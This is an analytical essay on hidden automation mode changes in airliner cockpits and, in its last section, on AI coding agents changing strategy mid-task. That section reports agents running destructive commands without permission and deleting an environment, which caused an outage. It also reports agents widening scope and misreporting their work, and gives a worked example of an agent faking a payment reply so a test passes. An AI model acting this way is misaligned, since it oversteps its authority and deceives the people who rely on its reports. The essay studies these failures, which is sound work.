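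In most mode changes, the automation uses authority that the pilots have delegated to it. Pilots who set a target altitude want the aircraft to level off there, and the switch to altitude capture carries out their decision. But people can delegate only what they could have understood they were handing over. The Turkish crew delegated the closing of the throttles at touchdown, but not at 2,000 feet on a false reading. They could not have considered that possibility, because nobody had told them which altimeter the autothrottle used.

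The Asiana crew's case is harder. HOLD was a normal feature of the aircraft, and a pilot who understood the automation better would have expected it. But Boeing's documents described it inadequately, so although the crew had accepted it to some degree, their acceptance was less informed than it should have been.

Dekker and Woods point out that pilots do not delegate all of the automation's authority. The manufacturer and the industry decide in advance that a protection can take over when the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits, and the crew on board has no say. Pilots accept this when they take the job, but they are consenting to the aircraft as a whole, not to a particular mode change.

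### It was displayed, and they could have overridden it

RETARD, HOLD and DR were all on display. A pilot whose job is to monitor the automation can hardly complain that information in front of him was hidden. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a sharper form of this objection, arguing that people who go along with an automated system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it are plausibly negligent. It treats people who know of the contrary evidence and defer to the machine anyway as a separate case.

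At Amsterdam, RETARD was in plain view for 100 seconds, but for the first 75 the engines would have been at or near idle in the correct mode too. A pilot who checked the speed, the levers and the rate of descent would have found nothing wrong. During that time the text of the annunciator was the only evidence of the wrong mode, and experiments show that airline pilots often fail to look at it. In the last 24 seconds the airspeed, shown on the instrument that pilots watch most, was also evidence. The charge of negligence is much stronger for those seconds, and it does not depend on whether anyone understood the automation.

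"Hidden" is too strong if it suggests concealment. At Amsterdam and San Francisco the displays showed the new mode, though the aircraft's behavior at first masked it. "Unnoticed" would be more accurate and leaves open whether the crews should have noticed.

The crew's power to override the automation is a better objection. The Dutch investigators listed three ways the Turkish crew could have saved the flight: pressing the go-around button, pushing the throttles forward and holding them there, or switching off the autothrottle. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would still have been enough when the stall warning began. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) also noted that every other crew that faced similar altimeter problems had solved them.

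A run of successes like this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If $n$ crews have faced a problem and none has crashed, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is about

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If, for illustration, 30 crews had dealt with the fault, the true failure rate could still have been almost 10 percent. The faulty altimeter also did not always trigger retard flare, so not all of these crews had faced the same situation.

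Before the stall warning, the Turkish pilots could overrule the autothrottle but did not know they needed to. Afterwards they knew they needed thrust, but their first attempt to add it failed because nobody held the levers. That was a mode error in the ordinary sense, since pushing the levers and letting go would have worked in the mode the crew thought they were in. The power to override therefore gives pilots effective authority only once they notice the problem and know which override works.

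The pilots were not locked out, so their loss of authority was temporary and partial. Under management by consent, the automation must have the pilots' approval before it changes mode. This rule would keep them from losing authority without knowing it, but it would increase their workload.

### Protections that save aircraft

Some uncommanded changes are clearly worth having. The alpha floor function on the A320 adds full thrust when the aircraft gets too slow, and a pilot who has let the speed decay has little claim to be asked first. The Asiana 214 accident supports giving automation more authority of this kind. The 777 had a function that could engage the autothrottle automatically when the speed fell too low, but it did not work in HOLD mode. The NTSB estimated that one that worked in HOLD would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

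This shows that a transfer of authority can be a good thing. It does not show that there was no transfer. Let $p$ be the share of activations in which the trigger is correct, $B$ the average benefit of a correct activation and $C$ the average harm of a false one. The protection is worth having when

$$pB > (1-p)C$$

$C$ is small when the crew sees a false activation at once and can stop it easily, so good feedback matters even for protections that are right nearly every time. Engineers can also raise $p$, for example by having the software compare two altimeters before acting on either. The flight control software on some 737s already made this comparison, but the Dutch investigators found that it had not entirely eliminated the unwanted retard mode.

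Pilots do not normally feel that they have lost authority when the automation switches to altitude capture, because they expect the change. The complaint about hidden transfers therefore applies only to mode changes that matter for the flight and that the crew neither expects nor notices.

### Can a machine hold authority?

A philosopher might object that authority cannot literally be transferred to a machine, because authority is a relation between people. A captain has authority over a first officer because both recognize the captain's right to give orders, whereas an autothrottle has no rights and gives no orders.

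Engineers use "control authority" more loosely, to mean which system is moving the elevators or the throttles and how far it may move them. The four steps need only this looser sense, which implies nothing about whether machines have rights. The objection still matters because it raises the question of who did decide, if the autothrottle cannot.

When a mode change works as designed, the best answer to who has authority is the people who wrote the mode logic. Boeing's engineers decided years before the flight to San Francisco that a 777 autothrottle in HOLD should not move the thrust levers. A crew that doesn't notice such a change is subject to a decision made in advance, for situations the engineers could only imagine. Those engineers have authority in the full sense, and their company can be answerable in court or to the regulator. But they are not on board, and the law does not make them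 responsible for the conduct of the flight.

The crash at Amsterdam does not fit even this version. Boeing's engineers had decided what should happen below 27 feet, and a faulty instrument triggered that response at the wrong height. Nobody at Boeing had decided that the engines should stay at idle while the speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet. The pilots lost effective authority over the thrust without anyone else gaining it.

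## Cockpit remedies: consent, clearer displays and formal checks

The engineers who write the mode logic decide most of what an uncommanded change will do, so most of the remedies are also up to them. Sarter and Woods ended their 1993 report with a list of possible remedies, starting with the simplest, which is to build fewer and less complicated modes.

### Fewer modes

If a system has $n$ modes and could switch from any of them to any other, a pilot has up to $n(n-1)$ transitions to learn. For the 25 or so modes on a typical airliner, that is about 600. The real number is much lower, since a thrust mode cannot turn into a lateral one. But it still grows faster than the number of modes, so removing one mode removes several transitions.

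Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design, started from scratch, that has seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing, with at most 42 transitions between them. Each automated way of flying corresponds to something a pilot would do by hand. The labels describe the flight path, for example CLIMB or LEFT TURN, so pilots don't have to memorize what each mode does.

Designers add modes for reasons that make sense individually. Sarter and Woods mention that customers want different features and that the best way to save fuel or fly precisely depends on the circumstances. Removing modes later is expensive. Mumaw wrote in 2021 that a handful of new interface designs had reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the interfaces on the newest jets had changed little. He blames economics, because manufacturers want to keep a common type rating, which lets pilots move between versions of an aircraft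 without qualifying again. A new interface also adds training costs and the risk that regulators won't approve it.

Simpler labels can also mislead if the logic behind them stays complicated. A display that showed DESCEND for both vertical speed mode and open descent would be easier to read but would hide the difference that mattered at Bangalore.

Some airlines apply a simple version of this remedy by forbidding their crews to use certain modes. Pilots then select from fewer modes, but the automation can still enter the forbidden ones by itself. A ban on selecting open descent would not have stopped it from engaging at Bangalore, where turning the altitude knob during capture was enough to trigger it.

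### Asking the pilot first

Automation can propose a change and wait until the pilot agrees, which is called management by consent, or go ahead unless the pilot objects, which is called management by exception. *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mainly because they wanted to stay in control. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

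The two arrangements differ in what happens when the pilot is too busy to respond. Suppose a share $q$ of the proposed changes is wrong. Let $H_w$ be the harm when a wrong change goes ahead, and $H_b$ the harm when a right change fails to happen. If the pilot responds, and checks equally carefully under both arrangements, the result is the same. If the pilot doesn't respond, exception lets every change through and consent blocks every change. Leaving aside the effort of answering, consent therefore does less harm when

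$$q H_w > (1-q) H_b$$

The chance that the pilot is too busy does not affect the comparison. For altitude capture, $q$ is tiny and $H_b$ is large, because an aircraft that waited for permission to level off would fly through its assigned altitude whenever the crew was distracted. For loading a new route into the flight management system, $H_b$ is usually small, since the crew can load it a minute later, so consent suits the route change much better. The inequality also fits the pilots' answer about tasks that are not critical, where $H_w$ is low. Their answers about time pressure and workload probably reflect the effort that the inequality leaves out.

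Consent protects the crew only if they recognize a wrong proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions, called clearances. Each descent had a different conflict. In some, the clearance contained incompatible goals, while in others it made sense but the automation carried it out inappropriately.

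The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so they let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation implemented the clearance, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson gives the example of some flight management systems that delete the altitude restrictions the crew has entered when the landing runway is changed. This is sensible if the new runway means approaching from the other direction, but the restrictions still apply if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway. Pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't check for it.

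Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. The same two weaknesses make pilots miss mode changes, so requiring consent does not avoid them. A pilot who cannot predict a mode change is in a poor position to judge a request for one.

Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, probably the same research, in which pilots received a clearance to "descend" to an altitude that was above them. Pilots whose system loaded clearances automatically were less likely to notice the error. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them started troubleshooting the autopilot, which was working. Loading a clearance by hand at least makes the pilot read the altitude.

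Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The second finding fits poorly with the theory that pilots miss problems because they trust automation too much. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well.

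Consent can worsen the responsibility-authority double bind if pilots approve changes they do not understand. The recorder would show that the crew agreed to the change, and an investigator could take this as proof that they had authority over it.

Sarter and Woods had considered a stricter version, in which every member of the team, human and machine, must agree to any input before it takes effect. This would have helped the Boeing 757 captain whose first officer started down in flight level change without his approval. But it would not catch an automatic transition, since nobody makes an input. Sarter and Woods also raised the main objection, that having everyone check everything seems counterproductive when automation and teamwork are supposed to reduce people's work. The extra questions would also come at the worst time, because mode changes cluster in climbs and approaches. The FAA's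 2003 design standard for automation advises against interrupting people when their workload is high.

The system could ask questions only about inputs that look wrong. A "forcing function" is a design that stops a person from continuing until a problem has been corrected. The system might refuse an impossible command, ignore an illegal one, or ask the user what they meant. Olson describes a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, in which the crew of a Boeing 757 wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R". The computer selected a beacon near Bogotá instead and nearly reversed the aircraft's course, in mountainous terrain. A human navigator would probably have asked whether the crew meant to turn away from their destination.

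Sarter and Woods point out that a forcing function works only if each intention has just one legitimate action or the system can infer what the user intends. A turn away from the destination is easy to flag, but lowering the target altitude during a descent is normal, so a system that cannot tell whether the pilot did it by mistake has to query every such command or none of them.

### Signals that pilots can feel

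Sarter and Woods also proposed announcing mode changes through channels other than vision, which is already overloaded on a flight deck. They cited Andrew Monk, who in 1986 cut mode errors at a computer keyboard by about a third by giving keystrokes a different sound in each mode.

Sarter later tested touch as a way to alert pilots to changes in the automation. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes a simulator experiment that she and her former student Aaron Sklar ran with 21 flight instructors. A third of the instructors received ordinary visual cues, another third wore a pager-like device that vibrated on the wrist, and the rest had both. The group with only visual cues noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The instructors who felt vibrations also reacted about a second faster to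 most events, and in one case took about two seconds instead of five.

Sarter reports in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that the advantage was largest when the pilots were busy managing the automation. The vibrations did not make them worse at following the flight path or spotting other traffic. The device could also convey a little about the kind of change by vibrating on the inner or the outer wrist. Pilots misinterpreted seven of 168 such signals, about 4 percent.

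Each group had only seven people, and the instructors averaged a little over 600 flying hours, far fewer than a typical airline pilot. Their explicit task was also to detect mode changes. The visual group missed 17 percent of the changes, about half the rate that Boeing's researchers gave for airline pilots, so the experiment probably made the annunciator look better than it is. Some pilots didn't notice the vibration when they were using that arm, and a shaking aircraft might mask it.

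Sarter compared touch signals with visual signals at the edge of vision, including a strip of light along the bottom of the screens. The visual signals also worked better than the standard annunciator, but pilots still missed a considerable number of mode changes. A follow-up study found that detection got worse when the background was moving and similar in color to the signals, as on most flight displays.

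A vibration prompts a pilot to look at the annunciator, but the pilot still has to know what the new mode will do. More than half the pilots in the Boeing 737 experiment did not know about the protection in vertical speed mode, and a vibration could only have alerted them to a change.

Pilots would also soon learn to ignore a signal that accompanied every mode change, because most changes are expected and harmless. Sarter cites a 1999 study by Daniel McFarlane that compared ways of interrupting people. Interrupting them immediately got a prompt response but caused more errors in the task they were doing. Letting them choose when to respond protected that task, but risked a late response. An autothrottle that closes the throttles at 2,000 feet justifies an immediate interruption, but designers would have to decide in advance which other changes do.

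### Showing what comes next

Pilots would need fewer alerts if they could see a change coming. Sarter and Woods suggested "history" displays, which would show what the crew had told the automation, what it had done since and what it would do next in the current modes. They noted that the last part is difficult because the automation's future behavior depends on events that have not happened yet. A display can predict altitude capture from the aircraft's height and rate of descent, but not that someone will turn the altitude knob during the capture.

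Mumaw's more modest proposal is an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could add to existing aircraft. It shows in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. The existing modes and controls can stay the same, which avoids many of the costs that have blocked full redesigns. But the complicated logic stays too, and pilots get one more thing to look at. The evidence for the display is still preliminary. *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations* (2020) describes a simulator study at NASA's Langley Research Center of a display concept called "Automation Does What?", aimed at crews who are unaware of what the automation will do next.

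Klaus Christoffersen and Woods explained the general purpose of such displays in a 2002 paper on making automated systems "team players", which set two requirements. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing, why, and where it is heading. Having the data somewhere on a screen is not enough. Directability means that people can easily redirect the automation as the situation changes, without choosing between leaving it alone and switching it off. Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues included both in a 2004 list of ten challenges for automation that works with people, and added that each party has to be reasonably predictable to the others.

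By this definition, the word RETARD on the display at Amsterdam was available data but provided little observability, because it did not show the crew that the autothrottle was acting on a false altimeter reading.

The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, shows what can happen without directability. The copilot accidentally engaged go-around mode during the approach. The autopilot trimmed the nose up to climb, while the pilots pushed it down with the elevators to continue the landing. On that aircraft, pushing against the autopilot did not disconnect it. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots could feel that something was opposing them, but they didn't work out what it was or how to stop it.

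Olson cites a study of glass cockpit pilots in which more than 75 percent of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control. This suggests that a disconnect button is not enough to let pilots direct the automation, since they mostly want it to do something slightly different.

The FAA's 2003 standard sets similar requirements in plainer language. An automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output, and allow manual override. The standard lets automation veto a user's action only when there is no time for the user to decide, which would cover a function like the A320's alpha floor. It is meant mainly for systems the FAA buys, such as air traffic control equipment, so aircraft manufacturers do not have to follow it.

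### Checking the mode logic with mathematics

Simulator tests find the confusions that a particular group of pilots runs into, while a formal check searches the automation's logic for every sequence of events that could confuse someone. Degani and Michael Heymann published a method for this in 2002. They model the machine as one state machine and the user's understanding of it as another, usually simpler one, then run the same events through both and look for points where the two don't match.

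The cruise control that surprised Degani is small enough to check by hand. Andre and Degani distinguish five states:

1. The system is off.
2. It is on, but no speed is set.
3. It has a stored speed but is not engaged, because the driver has braked.
4. It is engaged, but the driver is overriding it with the gas pedal.
5. It is engaged and holding the speed.

Nothing in the car showed whether the system was engaged, so a driver could reasonably track only who or what was controlling the speed at the moment.

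| Event | Cruise control | Driver's model |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches the system on and sets 40 mph | State 5 | Car controls the speed |
| Driver presses the gas pedal | State 4 | Driver controls the speed |
| Driver lifts off, and the car slows to 40 mph | State 5 | Driver controls the speed |

The two differ after the third event. The driver's model treats states 1 to 4 as one, but lifting off the pedal has a different result in state 4 than in the others. An "engaged" light that stayed on in states 4 and 5 would let the driver tell state 4 from states 1 to 3.

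The method can also show how much a driver may safely ignore. States 2 and 3 differ only in that the "resume" button engages the system in state 3 and does nothing in state 2. A driver who never presses "resume" can treat them as a single state, while one who uses every button needs all five. Manual writers and display designers can therefore work out exactly how simple an explanation can be without becoming false.

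Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of disagreement. The user may think the machine is in a mode that it is not in, as in the cruise control example. The machine may make a change that the user's model does not include. Or the user's model may include a change that the machine will not make, as when some pilots in the Boeing 737 experiment suggested ways of leaving approach mode that would not have worked.

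An airliner has far too many combinations of modes to check by hand, but model checking automates the search. The program starts from an initial state, tries every possible event, and does the same from each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state where the two models disagree, it prints the steps that led there. If it finds none, no sequence of events in the model leads to a disagreement. To keep the number of states finite, the engineer replaces continuous quantities like altitude with a few categories, such as "far from target", "capturing" and "at target".

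John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, used model checking in this way in a 2002 paper. His example came from a flight simulator. A crew climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88 adjusted their rate of climb just after the autopilot had started to capture the altitude. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. Rushby gave the model checker a simplified version of the autopilot's logic and a plausible model of what the pilots believed, and it found the sequence by itself. The problem closely resembles the one at Bangalore.

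NASA's Langley Research Center and the manufacturer Rockwell Collins tried formal methods on a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. According to Rosenkrans, the researchers analyzed only part of it but found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode. The result shows that competent engineers can build in such faults without noticing, but not how often the faults occur in certified aircraft, since the researchers had written this system as an example.

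A formal check can prove only what follows from the engineers' models. If the model of the autothrottle at Amsterdam had assumed that the radio altimeter always gives the true height, the check would have shown that the throttles close only near the ground. To find the danger, someone would first have had to allow for a false reading, and thinking of that possibility is already much of the work of finding the danger.

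The user's model is an even weaker point. A check against the model in the training manual can prove that a pilot who knows the manual will never lose track of the mode. Most of the pilots in the 737 experiment misunderstood the autothrottle, so the proof would not have applied to them. A check also cannot establish that a pilot will look at the display. It counts any label on the screen as information the pilot has, but pilots miss a large share of annunciated mode changes.

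Formal checks complement the other remedies well because they are good at finding rare sequences of events that no test pilot would think to try. Simulator studies are useful for learning what pilots believe and see.

### Callouts, certification rules and reviews

Airlines could not wait for new aircraft, so they started with procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends that crews check they have the right knob before changing a mode or target, and call out every mode change shown on the annunciator. The Air Transport Association, the trade body for US airlines, advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately, because many changes happen without pilot action.

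Callouts take almost no effort and may help the other pilot keep up. But a pilot has to see a change before calling it out, so callouts work best for modes the pilots selected themselves and worst for uncommanded ones. Björklund's eye-tracking results suggest that requiring callouts does not ensure that crews look at the mode display.

The Nagoya crash did the most to involve regulators. In June 1996, an FAA human factors team published *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*. It treated crews' difficulties with automation and mode awareness as a weakness of the whole system, including design, training and certification, and it recommended that regulators assess what errors new flight decks might cause.

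In 2006 the FAA amended section 25.1329, its rule on flight guidance systems, for the first time since 1964, and coordinated the new text with European regulators. The rule now requires designers to minimize crew errors and confusion about the system's behavior. The display must show the current mode, armed modes and transitions, and a switch's position does not count as an indication. These display requirements would have ruled out the interface in Degani's car. The autopilot also must not create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya.

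The rule's guidance lists sources of past errors, such as speed and heading knobs with the same shape. It also suggests an audible alert, which specialists call "bark before bite", when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct. Olson supports this with the case of a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine near San Francisco. The autopilot applied more and more control force to keep the wings level, and the crew did not realize how much until they disconnected it. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

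Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, applies to all the equipment the crew uses. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. These requirements are close to observability and directability, but they have legal force. The rule also requires, as far as practicable, that crews be able to manage the errors designers can reasonably expect them to make.

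Both rules apply mainly to new designs. An airliner can stay in production for decades under the rules in force when its type was first approved, and manufacturers have a financial reason to keep new versions similar to old ones. In 2003 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of American government and industry bodies, recommended that manufacturers follow guidelines for eliminating mode confusion in new designs. For existing designs, it asked for a study of what was feasible, followed by the changes the study supported.

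A joint government and industry working group, formed in 2006, updated the 1996 review. Rosenkrans quoted the group in 2008 as saying that design, training and operational use had improved greatly over the previous decade but that incident reports still suggested crews were having problems with the automation. In its final report, which the FAA published in 2013, the group found that pilots were still confusing modes and misprogramming the flight management system, and that some relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. The group recommended that airlines train and assess pilots on managing the flight path, with automation as one means of doing so, and the FAA issued guidance to that effect in 2022.

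## How AI agents change strategy during a task

Cockpit certification rules work because a manufacturer can list an aircraft's modes and the conditions for moving between them. AI agents have a few settings of this kind, but a language model chooses most of their steps during the task, and nobody has listed the possibilities in advance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI system as an agent if it takes in information from its surroundings, reasons about it with some independence and acts to achieve a user's goals. The best data on how agents change strategy come from agents that write software.

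### Reading, deciding and acting

A coding agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, and an ordinary program around it called a harness. The harness gives the model tools for opening and editing files and running commands. At each step, it sends the model the text so far, which includes the user's request, any standing instructions and the results of earlier steps. The model produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and starts again.

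Let $c_t$ be the text at step $t$, $a_t$ what the model produces, and $o_t$ the result that comes back. The loop is then

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus a_t \oplus o_t$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, which gives each possible next step a probability, and $\oplus$ means adding text at the end. The software draws a step according to those probabilities.

Unlike the cockpit equation, which had a variable for the active modes, this one has no variable for the strategy. Any plan the agent follows exists only as text in $c_t$ or as the model's tendency to continue as it began. The model chooses again at every step, so the strategy can change at any step, and the software keeps no record of the change apart from the steps themselves.

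Several parts of the loop can cause an agent to change strategy. A result $o_t$, such as an error message, can suggest that the current method won't work. The model may also depart from the plan without such a result. When the context $c_t$ gets too long, the harness may shorten it and lose part of the plan. The company that runs the product can also replace $\pi$ with a different model partway through the task.

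### Settings that the product defines

Many coding agents have a permission setting, which determines whether the agent must ask before editing a file or running a command. The choice of model is another setting. Both are modes in the sense used for aircraft, because they set the means and limits of the agent's work and the harness stores their current values. The function $m_{t+1} = f(m_t, u_t, x_t)$ applies to them unchanged.

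The best-documented uncommanded change of this kind is automatic fallback to another model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and claimed record scores on two programming benchmarks in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. It also judged the model capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that legitimate security work can trigger the classifiers.

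At first, users mostly had to find this out for themselves. Only an early test version of the command-line tool displayed a notice, though OpenAI promised one in its other products within days. The request logs did include the name of the model that answered. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a user of OpenAI's agent Codex wrote that it became slower one afternoon and had a "very different feeling". The user switched on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. This is a single anonymous account, and the log shows which model answered but not why. The user noticed the change from the system's behavior before seeing it on any display, as crews often do.

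Anthropic hid a safeguard more thoroughly in June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had covertly limited how useful a new model was for AI research. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the policy was in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies it. Readers of the card could therefore learn that the limits existed, but no user could tell when they applied.

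Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that this takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives. The company then called this the wrong tradeoff, apologized, and made flagged requests fall back visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The claim about false positives was also hard to check, because users who don't know about a limit can't report when it is wrongly applied to them.

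*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes Anthropic's rules for two later models. Automatic switching is on by default. When a switch occurs, the user sees a notice, the answer names the model that produced it, and the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. If users turn automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do. The default is close to management by exception, although the user can object only after the switch, while turning it off results in management by consent.

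The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. An agent can therefore trigger a fallback by opening a document while its user is doing something else. This is an automatic transition. If a user asks a harmless question that the classifier wrongly flags as dangerous, the fallback is an indirect transition. Switching back may not last, because the text that triggered the classifier is still in $c_t$ and can trigger it again.

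A fallback changes which model chooses the agent's remaining steps, and the new model has to continue from work that another model began. The fallback does not by itself change the agent's strategy.

### Changes that nobody has listed

An agent changes strategy when it changes its method, scope or working objective during a task. A change of method can be drastic. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours.

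An agent can widen the scope of a trivial task. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked why one slide in a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent changed the format of the whole presentation, which the developer had wanted in landscape.

An objective can also change gradually. One example from Wang and colleagues is a Claude agent that was supposed to make a profit running an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into cutting prices to zero and giving away stock until the business went broke. It would be hard to identify the sale at which the objective changed.

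Constraints can disappear for a more mechanical reason. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), the company credits compaction with improving its coding model's work on long tasks. But suppose a user's first message includes a rule against touching the customer database, and the summary leaves it out. From then on the model has no trace of the rule. If each summary keeps a given rule with probability $q$, the rule survives $n$ summaries with probability

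$$q^n$$

If a rule has a 95 percent chance of surviving each summary ($q = 0.95$), which is only a guess, it has about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. A harness can avoid this loss by storing standing instructions separately, though that doesn't help with a rule the user mentioned in passing. The reverse problem arose at Bangalore, where the automation had stored an altitude and the crew had to remember it.

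An agent can change strategy only if it already had one. Some agents write out a plan, but often there is only the user's request, which leaves a lot open. One developer in Tang and colleagues' data asked whether a web page could have "pagination" and got endless scrolling instead of page buttons. The agent had guessed poorly about something the request left open, but it had not changed strategy. Tang and colleagues attribute 44 percent of the episodes in which agents misread a developer's intent to gaps in the request.

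### A payment test that passes

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to repair a failing test. The test sends a $20 charge to a practice version of the payment company's service and checks that the reply is "approved". The agent's computer cannot reach that service.

| Step | What the agent does | Decision that passes to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the test, which fails because the service doesn't answer | None |
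| 2 | Concludes that the connection is the problem | Where the fault lies |
| 3 | Continues without stopping to ask | Whether to go ahead without the service |
| 4 | Replaces the call to the service with an invented reply, "approved" | What the payment company would answer |
| 5 | Runs the test again, sees it pass and stops work on the fault | What counts as repaired |
| 6 | Leaves the invented reply in place | What the test will check from now on |

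The owner delegated the decision in step 2 by asking for a repair, since a repair requires a diagnosis. The owner had no reason to expect the decisions in steps 3 to 6, so did not knowingly delegate them. The Turkish Airlines crew were in a similar position with their autothrottle.

With an invented reply, the test no longer shows whether the shop can take payments, which is presumably what the owner wanted to know. Programmers often replace outside services with stand-ins, called mocks, so that tests run quickly and without a network, and the agent would have done good work if the owner had wanted that kind of test.

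A little probability shows how much the test has lost. Suppose the original test passes 99 percent of the time when the payment company would accept the shop's charges, and 5 percent of the time when it would not. A pass then multiplies the odds that charges will go through by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.05} \approx 20$$

With the invented reply, the test passes in both cases and the factor is 1. If the shop sends its charges in a format the payment company no longer accepts, the test will still pass while every customer's payment fails. The new test can still check what the shop does after an approval, such as marking the order as paid.

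At first, the agent's objective was to get the shop's payment code working, and the test was a way to check that. By step 5, its objective is to make the test pass. The two objectives called for much the same steps while the service was available, so the difference did not show. The owner will find out only by reading the changed code or if the agent's closing message mentions the substitution, because the test result looks the same whether the service's reply is real or invented.

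### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues studied how agents go wrong in ordinary use by collecting 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. Developers had published 14,789 of these as chat histories with a tool called SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from developers who had agreed to public logging in early 2026. Some developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and others used the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks.

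GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted candidate episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. It checked each candidate against the quoted evidence, which reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes. It then labelled what went wrong in each episode, why, how much damage it did and whether anyone fixed it.

| What went wrong | All episodes (%) | Editor (%) | Command line (%) |
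|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the stated scope | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Issued malformed commands | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

The columns add up to more than 100 because about 30 percent of episodes have more than one label. The percentages are shares of episodes, not sessions, so they do not mean that agents broke a constraint in 38 percent of sessions. Tang and colleagues report that a session had a 51.9 percent chance of containing an episode if the previous session in the same project did, and 33.6 percent otherwise. If the share of sessions with an episode stays constant from one session to the next, these figures imply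 that it is about 41 percent.

Agents broke constraints by, for example, marking tasks as done before getting the approval they had been asked to wait for, or running destructive commands without permission. One agent turned a small change to a single database column into a full migration. Tang and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the broken constraints to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received. They used this category only when no more specific cause fitted, so it explains little.

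They attribute 4.3 percent of all episodes to lost context, meaning that the agent did not carry earlier decisions or constraints forward. That would include both rules lost in summaries and rules that were still in the model's context but that it failed to apply. They could not determine a cause for another 27 percent.

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But among the episodes where the session showed how they ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3 percent, and after the developer objected in 91 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers watching closely, which will be harder as agents take on longer tasks.

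Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them. As with the shift from wrong actions to omissions on the flight deck, broken constraints may have become less frequent even though their share grew. The fall in episodes per message may also partly reflect growing use of the command line, where episodes are less frequent.

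Tang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and measured its errors. Two people checked 200 episodes and accepted 93 percent as genuine. The model's labels matched the human labels 84 percent of the time for what went wrong, 72 percent for causes and 64 percent for severity. The human judges agreed with each other on causes only 65 percent of the time, so part of the difficulty is that causes are hard to judge. The study also covered only developers willing to publish their sessions, who may not be typical.

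For measuring unannounced strategy changes, the bigger limitation is that the study counts only what developers objected to. If $N$ changes took place, the number in the data is roughly

$$N \cdot p_{\text{notice}} \cdot p_{\text{object}}$$

where $p_{\text{notice}}$ is the chance that the developer noticed a change and $p_{\text{object}}$ the chance that a developer who noticed it complained. Developers are less likely to notice a change that the agent does not mention, so the data underrepresent exactly those changes.

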